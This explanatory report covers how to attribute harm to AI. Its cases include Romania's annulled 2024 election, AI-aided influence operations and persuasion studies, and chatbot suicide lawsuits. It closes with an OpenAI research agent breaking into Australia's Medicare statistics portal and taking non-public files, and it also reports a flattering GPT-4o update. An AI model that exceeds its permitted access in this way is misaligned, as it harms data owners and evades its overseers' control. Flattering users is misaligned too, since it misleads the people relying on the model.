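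The Commission also explains why campaign violations are harder to judge than counting errors. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 over irregularities that included the handling of postal votes. In such cases, a judge can compare the number of affected ballots with the winner's margin, but nobody can count how many votes an unlabeled video changed. Still, campaign rules would lose much of their force if judges could never annul an election over gross breaches of them.

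### Whether it could have changed the result

Georgescu finished 3.79 points ahead of Ciolacu. If the operation brought him people who would otherwise have stayed at home, it put him in the runoff only if it supplied about one in six of his votes, which is more than 330,000. If it took all the votes from Ciolacu, it would have needed about as many, because losing them would have kept Georgescu out of the runoff only if he also fell behind Lasconi. If it took them equally from Ciolacu and Lasconi, about one in nine of his votes would have been enough.

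A much smaller effect could have changed who faced Georgescu. If the operation took 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it put her in the runoff instead of him. This may be the best argument that the irregularities could have affected the outcome, though it was not among the Court's stated grounds. But the margin was so small that the same argument applies to almost anything that influenced the vote, including lawful advertising and the weather.

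Defenders of the annulment can also point out that Georgescu was barely known a few weeks before the vote. Most Americans already had firm views of Trump and Clinton in 2016, so a post could change little, but a video introducing Georgescu could give a discontented voter someone new to choose. He had undeclared financial support, coordinated accounts and, on later evidence, the help of a Russian-linked network that had spent years preparing the audience. Requiring proof within two weeks that an operation changed the result would protect any operation that could hide the evidence for that long. Removing Georgescu after he took office would also have been much harder.

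Some researchers who accept that the interference took place still think Georgescu's popularity was real. The Wilson Center article quotes Anda Iulia Solea, a lecturer in cybercrime, who attributes it largely to frustration with mainstream parties. Lasconi also ran against the political establishment, without help from the network, and she and Georgescu together won more than 40 percent of the vote. The Green European Journal found that neither the Court nor the prosecutors had shown how the interference altered voting. The size of the PNL-funded campaign is known, and even that campaign would have needed an implausibly large effect to put Georgescu in the runoff. If its 2.4 million views had all come from different voters, about 10 percent of those voters would have had to switch to him, even if the switchers came equally from his two closest rivals. That is far more than experiments on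 political advertising usually find, although those mostly concern better-known candidates.

The annulment also discarded the votes of people the operation never reached. Lasconi called it "trampling on democracy", according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). The ruling took away her place in the runoff, but it also removed her opponent, Georgescu. In a poll soon afterwards, 62 percent of Romanians thought the decision was bad. By January 2026, another poll found Georgescu to be the country's most trusted politician, at 36 percent. That poll is poor evidence of how people felt in November 2024, because the annulment may have won him sympathy.

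Both sides can be right about their main point. There is strong evidence that somebody ran a covert and partly illegal campaign for Georgescu, but only weak evidence that the campaign put him in first place. The legal dispute is over how much doubt about a result justifies annulling it.

### The state of the dispute in late 2026

Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025 against George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR. He had promised a report explaining the annulment. His office expected it by the end of January 2026, then by the end of April, and then later in the year.

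AUR was the first to publish, on November 23, 2026, with a document of more than 400 pages by Laura Gherasim, one of its deputies, whose title is a question about how the votes of 9.4 million citizens came to be annulled. According to *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026), it covers the ruling, the intelligence notes, the TikTok campaign and the European Commission's role. AUR is not a neutral source, as it had earlier called the annulment a "state coup". Dan said he did not think the document added anything.

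Four days later Dan told reporters in Brussels that the election had been annulled over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). The remark caused such confusion that he issued a clarification the same day, which Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan aduce clarificări privind interferența Rusiei în alegerile din 2024* (2026) quotes at length. He said he had meant only the legal basis for the annulment. The Court's reasoning did not refer to Russia or depend on whether the operator was a state. Dan still maintained that Russia had interfered, and said that the prosecutors' report proved it.

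Dan's clarification matches the text of the ruling. But officials had spent two years defending the annulment by citing Russian interference, so many Romanians saw his statement as a retreat. Cristi Danileț, a former judge, accused him of deepening the confusion (Tescan, 2026, *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale*). On December 3, Dan said that his report, still unpublished, would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

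Waiting for the prosecutors' findings would have meant letting the runoff go ahead. The Venice Commission notes that some legal systems allow a court to revise an election's validation when new evidence appears, and a few permit it even after the winner has taken office. Where the law allows that, a court can wait for better evidence, but it may then have to remove a sitting president. A court that cannot wait can still separate its findings about what happened from its findings about whether it changed the result. In December 2024 the judges had reasonable grounds to find undeclared spending and unlabeled advertising, but much weaker grounds to conclude that these had decided who reached the runoff.

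Later disclosure can answer many factual questions. Account lists, payment records and contracts could show who controlled the 25,000 accounts, who altered the PNL's campaign and whether anyone in Moscow gave instructions. TikTok's data could show how many of Georgescu's views came from paid or coordinated promotion. None of this would show how Romanians would have voted without the operation, unless somebody surveyed the same voters before and after they saw the videos, as YouGov did in the United States in 2016. Proof of Russian involvement found in 2025 or 2026 can show that the judges' suspicions were well founded, but it cannot supply the reasoning they left out.

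## Separating AI's contribution from other causes

Romania's judges cited artificial intelligence in their ruling but did not estimate how much it had added to Georgescu's campaign. Even an exact count of the votes the TikTok videos moved would not have measured this, because people could have filmed and posted similar videos without AI. AI's contribution is the effect people had with it minus the effect the same people would have had without it.

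### Output, reach and effect

An operation can more than double its output with AI and gain very little. Suppose a group runs a fake news site (all numbers here are invented). Each month influencers spread ten of its stories, which reach 50,000 people each, while every other article gets about 20 readers. No reader sees two articles, and one reader in 1,000 changes their mind.

| Each month | Without AI | With AI |
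|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Readers of the ten stories that influencers spread | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Readers of all other articles | 19,800 | 47,800 |
| Total readers | 519,800 | 547,800 |
| People who change their minds | 520 | 548 |

AI raises output by 140 percent and readership by 5 percent. With AI, the operation affects 548 people, 28 more than it would have without AI. Someone who noticed that 1,400 of the 2,400 articles existed only because of AI might credit it with 58 percent of the effect, or about 320 people, which is more than ten times the true number.

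AI adds so little here because the site always had enough articles but lacked stories that influencers would spread. If AI helped the group write two more such stories a month, total readership would reach about 648,000 and AI's contribution would rise from 28 people to 128.

AI's contribution also depends on how much the people using it could have produced without it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height in 2016, or two or three per person. At that rate, five people would produce about a dozen. If those five used a language model to publish 1,000 pieces a week, nearly all of the output would be AI's contribution, whereas the agency could have published as much without AI.

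The contributions of different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a false story spreads only if a paid influencer shares it and the site looks genuine, which takes a steady supply of AI-written filler. Removing either the influencer or the filler would reduce the effect to zero, so each one's contribution is the whole effect. AI and the influencer can therefore each be responsible for everything the operation achieved.

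### What else changes when AI arrives

Investigators cannot observe the same operation without AI, so they usually compare the months before an operator adopted AI with the months after, or people who saw the AI material with people who did not. Either comparison counts the effects of any other differences between the periods or groups as effects of AI.

People who saw the material may already have agreed with it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts reached strong Republicans far more than other people, so a single survey after the election would have found the exposed group much more favorable to Trump even if the posts had persuaded nobody. AI could widen this kind of gap. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of India and Taiwan, found that AI's practical benefits were communicating efficiently across languages and formats and evading detection.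 An operator who uses AI to translate posts for a sympathetic audience abroad may gain many followers without changing any minds.

Rival campaigns may be using AI at the same time. Talarico faced a Republican AI-generated ad as well as the fake videos, so even a reliable finding that AI-made material had hurt him would not have shown how much of the damage came from Russia.

A platform can also change what people see, and even what they think, while an influence operation does nothing new. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X to a chronological feed or the platform's own selection for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the platform's selection made people's political opinions more conservative. An operation with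 conservative themes would have looked more persuasive among those users even if they had read none of its posts. Ranking changes can also work against an operation. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), Facebook's changes made news less visible in those years, so a fake news site that adopted AI in 2023 could have lost readers there even if its articles had improved.

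A news event can create both AI-generated material and an audience for it. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated their military capabilities during the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel in 2025 and 2026. People look for footage during a war, so Iranian material would probably have drawn more viewers than usual in those months whether or not its makers had used AI.

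Operators may also adopt AI because they have just received more money. Suppose a contractor that publishes 100 posts a day doubles its staff and starts using AI in the same month, and then publishes 240. If output grows in proportion to staff, the larger team would have published 200 without AI, so AI's contribution is 40 posts a day. Outsiders see only the rise from 100 to 240 and would probably attribute all 140 extra posts to AI.

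### Before and after at DC Weekly

The best evidence from a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet and whose switch to AI can be dated to the day. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda*. Linvill, who tracked the Talarico videos, is a co-author. The site existed to make invented stories look like news, and most of its other articles were filler from real outlets. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated its invented story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

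Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied that filler almost word for word, mainly from the Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, and RT. From that day, the articles kept the facts, quotations and pictures of stories on Fox News or in Russian state media but reworded the text. One article published that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed the operation that December, and they analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November.

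The site's switch is close to a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes one condition and leaves the others much the same. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before it. The researchers chose the busier months because publication had slowed sharply in the two months just before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Their measure of the site's topic diversity also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. That is an increase of about 55 percent, although they describe the new figure as almost twice the old one.

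To test persuasiveness, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read them. The readers rated how far they agreed with an article's main point and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

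So the operators more than doubled their output with no measurable loss in each article's persuasiveness. We can infer little from this about the operation's effect, because the researchers' record contains the articles, their dates and their pictures, but no count of readers. The record fills in the top row of the invented table and the rate at which readers change their minds, but not the rows in between. It also leaves open whether the yacht story needed the AI filler around it, since the site already looked like a news outlet when its filler was copied.

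The researchers acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed when it adopted AI, and the lull before the switch makes this a real possibility. The operators may have wound down the old method while they prepared the new one, which would make the lull part of the switch. But they may equally have run short of money and then received more, which paid for AI and for other things. Seventeen days after the switch, the Hamas-led attack on Israel gave news sites more to write about. The shift toward articles about guns and crime persisted when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but they did not apply that control to the number of articles.

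Comparing DC Weekly with a similar site that never adopted AI would have helped separate AI's effect from other causes. If that site had published 1.5 times as many articles over the same months, the increase left to attribute to AI would be 2.4 / 1.5, or 1.6 times. A close match would have been hard to find, because DC Weekly was the only outlet in its network that claimed to be in the United States.

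In an earlier survey experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) similarly found that articles by GPT-3 could be as persuasive as the foreign propaganda they imitated, at least when a person edited the prompt or selected the best output. Both studies tested articles written by a model that is now several generations old. More recent experiments have tested conversations.

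### Persuasion in experiments and in daily use

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had weeks to prepare and were offered cash bonuses for doing well.

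AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than canvassers and 4.6 more than debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. That advantage had come from volume, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. In a separate test with a real £1 bonus, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7.

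Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. Participants had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

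The researchers also translated the results into a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift on that question is indistinguishable from zero (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7), but a more sensitive three-question index showed a small effect.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen an issue with many natural openings. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had encountered it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40 percent never saw an argument. Those who did see one were not much more persuaded, with an estimated shift about a fifth of that from the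 open conversation, probably because the covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words compared with 212.

The ballot figures and the British scores are in different units, so a 21-point shift in the share of people who support a policy is not comparable with a 13-point shift in average agreement. The American study also reports movement on a five-point scale, which spans four points. Dividing that movement by four and multiplying by 100 makes it roughly comparable with the British scores.

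| Persuasion | When researchers measured it | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with AI, Britain | Immediately | 12.9 |
| The same conversations | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 |
| Conversation with a human persuader, Britain | Immediately | 7.3 |
| The same conversations | 5 to 10 months later | 0.4 |
| Open conversation with AI, United States | Immediately | About 12 |
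| Covert persuasion over eight weeks, United States | At the end of the eight weeks | About 1 |

The two studies agree closely on the effect of an open conversation and differ mainly in how often one takes place. The table also shows that the gap between 21 points and 1 is partly due to timing, because the American researchers measured the effect within minutes. If it faded as much as the British one did, about 3 of the 21 points would remain some months later.

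The British results are a poor basis for estimating what AI did in a past incident. Participants were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation, whereas the Talarico videos and the Burke Institute's posts reached people who were scrolling past. Some covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold conversations, but an investigator would still have to know how many people replied, and for how long. The estimate also depends on what would have happened without AI. Compared with a debater, AI's contribution to one conversation is 4.6 points. But an operation without AI would seldom have had a debater for each voter, and if the alternative was no conversation, AI's contribution is the full 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about society as a whole, and note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness does.

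The American results do not transfer easily either. They concern a chatbot whose owner secretly changes its instructions, and most influence operations do not control a chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and picked an issue on which few people have firm opinions. They expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. But the study could also have underestimated the effect, because the instructions were restrained to avoid suspicion, the researchers did not train the model to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. Even with the restrained instructions, people who used the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

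A low average effect also gives little reassurance about a close race. The interval for covert persuasion easily includes the 0.4 points that would have reversed the 2016 election. Showing that a company tilted an election through its chatbot would require evidence of what the chatbot told voters and how many of them asked. Lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with a chatbot center on the same unknown, which is what a person would have done without the chatbot.

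### The dispute over the 2020 Facebook experiments

Better access to platform data would remove some of this uncertainty, but researchers with unusually good access still ran into a confound. For the 2020 US election, Meta let Andrew Guess and 16 other outside academics work with its own researchers to design experiments on Facebook and Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned consenting users to a reverse chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Over three months these users saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

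The experiment compared a chronological feed with Meta's algorithmic feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. During that period, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to make unreliable news less visible after the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) examined a different set of Meta's data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had fallen by about 24 percent. The measures therefore changed the algorithmic feed, which was the experiment's baseline for judging the chronological feed.

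Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. If the temporary measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent and left the other feed alone, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 78 (59.1 / 0.76). That is 22 percent below the chronological feed's share, roughly half the reported difference. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop in views did not coincide exactly with the experiment.

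Random assignment protected the experiment from most of the confounds that trouble investigators. Both groups experienced the same campaign and news, so these could not explain a difference between them. The comparison is valid for the algorithm as it worked that autumn, but it does not show how Facebook's usual algorithm compares with a chronological feed, although many readers thought it did.

The original authors replied that their conclusions stood and that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. It is less clear whether they knew enough about the emergency measures. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Michael Wagner, the project's independent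 observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

Critics have since also questioned the terms of the collaboration. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, credit the academics with real safeguards, including Wagner's appointment, but argue that Meta's exclusive control of the data made the work hard for others to replicate. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that Meta controlled how the researchers coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The critics are more convincing on that narrow point, because a general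 warning about other ranking systems does not tell readers that the system changed halfway through.

The Facebook experiment found no change in attitudes, but it tested only the switch from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, so it could have missed an influence that had already changed whom people followed. In the X experiment, switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed their opinions, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. Users who received the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they returned to the chronological feed.

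Tucker and Allen point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that later changes to a platform can invalidate findings even when the company cooperates. An investigator who wants to know whether AI increased an operation's reach in a particular month therefore needs the dates of the platform's ranking changes as well as the operation's posts. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the public still did not know exactly when most of the 63 measures were in place or what effects they had.

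## When a full record exists: chatbot lawsuits and AI agents

Many disputes about influence operations arise mainly from missing records, such as TikTok's account data in Romania or the dates of Meta's ranking changes. Incidents involving chatbots and AI agents can leave much fuller records. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, the parties can often read every message the user and the model exchanged. When an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or code terminal) does damage, its developer may have a time-stamped log of each step. If missing records were the main obstacle to attributing harm, attribution should be easy in both kinds of incident.

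### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to ThePrint, they allege that the chatbot guided him on a method and offered to help him write a suicide note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a seller liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines also argue that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

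In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

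Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, which could defeat the strict liability claims elsewhere. According to the article, the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation.

States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A state that sues over misleading claims usually has to prove what the company told the public and why it was misleading, but not that the product killed a particular person. The states could therefore win without anyone establishing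 what caused any of the deaths.

### What a transcript proves

A complete chat log shows what each side wrote and when. It can also show which version of the model replied, which matters because some plaintiffs blame a particular version. Zane Shamblin's parents, for example, allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

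Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same chat log. According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam did so 213 times. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). All of these counts can be correct. A mention of suicide may be a warning or an encouragement, and a suggestion to seek help means less if the next reply resumes the harmful conversation. OpenAI is right to the extent that someone has to read the messages in sequence, since lawyers pick the excerpts that appear in a complaint.

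The log does not directly record whom Raine talked to offline, what he made of ChatGPT's replies or what else was going on in his life. OpenAI says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. That is relevant evidence, but it is a teenager's own account, and the court would want to compare it with medical records and the memories of people who knew him.

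### Can it happen, and did it happen here?

In drug and toxic chemical cases, courts distinguish general causation (whether the product can cause this kind of harm in anyone) from specific causation (whether it did so in this person). A transcript bears mostly on specific causation, and even there it provides only part of the evidence.

In November 2025, lawyers for Shamblin's parents and other plaintiffs filed a memorandum making the general claim that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The studies cited in that passage include a pilot of chatbots meant to ease the distress of young cancer patients and a review of brain scans in schizophrenia, neither of which tested whether talking to a chatbot brings on psychosis. The memorandum was a request to group cases, which doesn't require proof of causation. The lawyers may present other evidence later, but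 it will need to be stronger than this to prove the claim.

Deaths among users can't establish general causation by themselves, because ChatGPT has so many users. The same memorandum reports 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 people in a group of 67.7 million would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have written to it about their despair. One would therefore expect to find a few dozen distressing transcripts whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide, lowers it or has no effect. ChatGPT's replies can still be evidence of fault, and specific encouragement or practical help is much harder to dismiss as coincidence.

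Epidemiologists would ask instead how often the harm occurs among users and among similar people who are not users. The ratio of the two rates is the relative risk, R. If nothing else differs between the groups, the share of harmed users whom the product harmed is

(R − 1) / R.

| Relative risk | Share of the harmed users whose harm the product caused |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
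| 4 | 75% |

A case that rests on statistics alone would need a relative risk above 2 to meet the more-likely-than-not standard, and some American courts have looked for one. The relative risk would be hard to estimate for chatbots because people may confide in them when already in distress, which would push it above 1 even if the conversations had no effect.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if a chatbot helps some people and harms others, which is plausible for a product that both recommends help and, allegedly, encourages suicide. Suppose that, without the chatbot, 10 people in a group of 100,000 would die by suicide. The chatbot dissuades 3 of them and leads 4 other people to their deaths, so 11 people die. R is then 1.1, and the formula attributes 9 percent of the deaths to the chatbot, when it actually caused 4 of the 11, or 36 percent. A low relative risk would therefore be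 a weaker defense for OpenAI than it looks, and the evidence in an individual transcript would matter more.

### But-for and substantial factor

Courts usually test specific causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the but-for test. This test gives an odd answer when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either one would have burned down, each arsonist can say that the house would have been lost anyway. In such cases courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. It doesn't have to be the only cause.

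The substantial-factor test is less helpful to the families than it sounds, because the California instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Except in cases like the two fires, that makes it equivalent to the but-for test, so the Raines will probably have to address what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is a serious argument about this. But most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so a long history of them does not make the death inevitable. American courts also generally hold a defendant responsible for harming an unusually vulnerable person, even if a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed. And a history of risk can count against the company, since a user who describes it gives the system a reason for caution.

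The answer also depends on what the incident is compared with. A lawsuit over a defective design compares what happened with what would have happened if the product had been safer. For Raine, that might be a ChatGPT that ended the conversation or alerted somebody. AI's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with no AI at all. A teenager with no chatbot might have talked to a friend, searched the web or kept his thoughts to himself, while a teenager with a safer chatbot might have been steered toward a doctor. OpenAI could therefore be liable for not making ChatGPT safer, even if ChatGPT did no harm on balance compared with having no chatbot.

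Suicide raises a further difficulty because the person who died made the final decision. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone whose negligence causes an uncontrollable impulse to suicide can be liable, but that the suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person could have controlled the impulse. Applying that rule requires evidence of the person's state of mind near the end. A transcript may be better evidence of this than courts have had before, but judging whether the person had control would still require a psychiatrist.

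OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, objected to this defense, calling it "disturbing" that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". The terms-of-use defense concerns who shares the blame and doesn't show that ChatGPT played no part.

In cases of violence, another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the victim. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to give a warning that would have stopped it. If the court agrees that there was no duty, the case ends without a finding on causation. A transcript would help the plaintiff show what ChatGPT received, but it would not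 by itself show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

### One record, two deaths

The Stein-Erik Soelberg case shows how specific causation can split into separate questions even when the record is the same. Soelberg, a former tech worker who had been talking to ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One suit, in California state court, concerns her death. His estate filed another in federal court in December 2025 over his own death. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit, arguing that the first would address the same issues.

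Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He accepted that the cases overlapped, but Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Daily Journal (2026) notes that the legal claims in the two suits are the same. A jury could reasonably find that the same messages contributed to one death and not the other.

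California's courts are trying to handle the common questions together. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition on February 3 to coordinate 12 suits from four counties. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which brought the suit over Adams's death, opposed it. Coordination makes sense for general causation, because the same experts would otherwise testify about the same product a dozen times, but each family still has to prove its own case. It also delayed the suits, which Murphy paused until a coordination judge took over. On August 4 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

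Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced another three lawsuits on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In their rulings, Conway, Murphy and Seeborg decided which claims could proceed and where, without weighing evidence about what caused a death.

### Three kinds of cause in an agent incident

An AI agent can do harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a man who asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network. The agent then made changes he had not asked for, and the computer stopped working. Investigators of such an incident have to work out why the system acted as it did, but they need not look for a hidden culprit.

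Ezell and colleagues borrow a method from aviation, where accident investigators trace causes from an organization's practices down to a pilot's mistake. They sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three kinds.

System factors come from how the developer built and set up the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the software that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the job needs, or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handles the task. An agent may overlook something (observation), misread what it means (understanding), choose badly among the options (decision-making) or carry out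 a sound plan incorrectly (action execution). These terms classify behavior and don't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

The categories overlap, and one incident normally has causes of each kind, which suggest different repairs. For example, a customer support agent might look up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If the order database limits how often the agent can query it, the agent may sometimes give generic advice instead. The limit is a contextual factor. The agent's failure to tell the customer that it hadn't seen the orders could be a decision-making error, and the developer's failure to plan for the limit is a system factor.

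A developer can have all the records and still be unsure which system factor caused a model's behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model in several of the lawsuits, excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own training data, methods and test results, but its explanation was tentative. It said that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined. This uncertainty is a problem for a plaintiff who blames the model's design, because it leaves unclear which decision was faulty.

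### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. (Some accounts date the breach to June 18, which it still was in the United States.)

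Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct who knew what. The government tabled the messages in parliament on November 23 at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
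| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| By September 24 | The government makes the breach public | 97 |

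OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the first 54 days may have passed before anybody there knew. The next 29 days, before the company reported it, are harder to excuse. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

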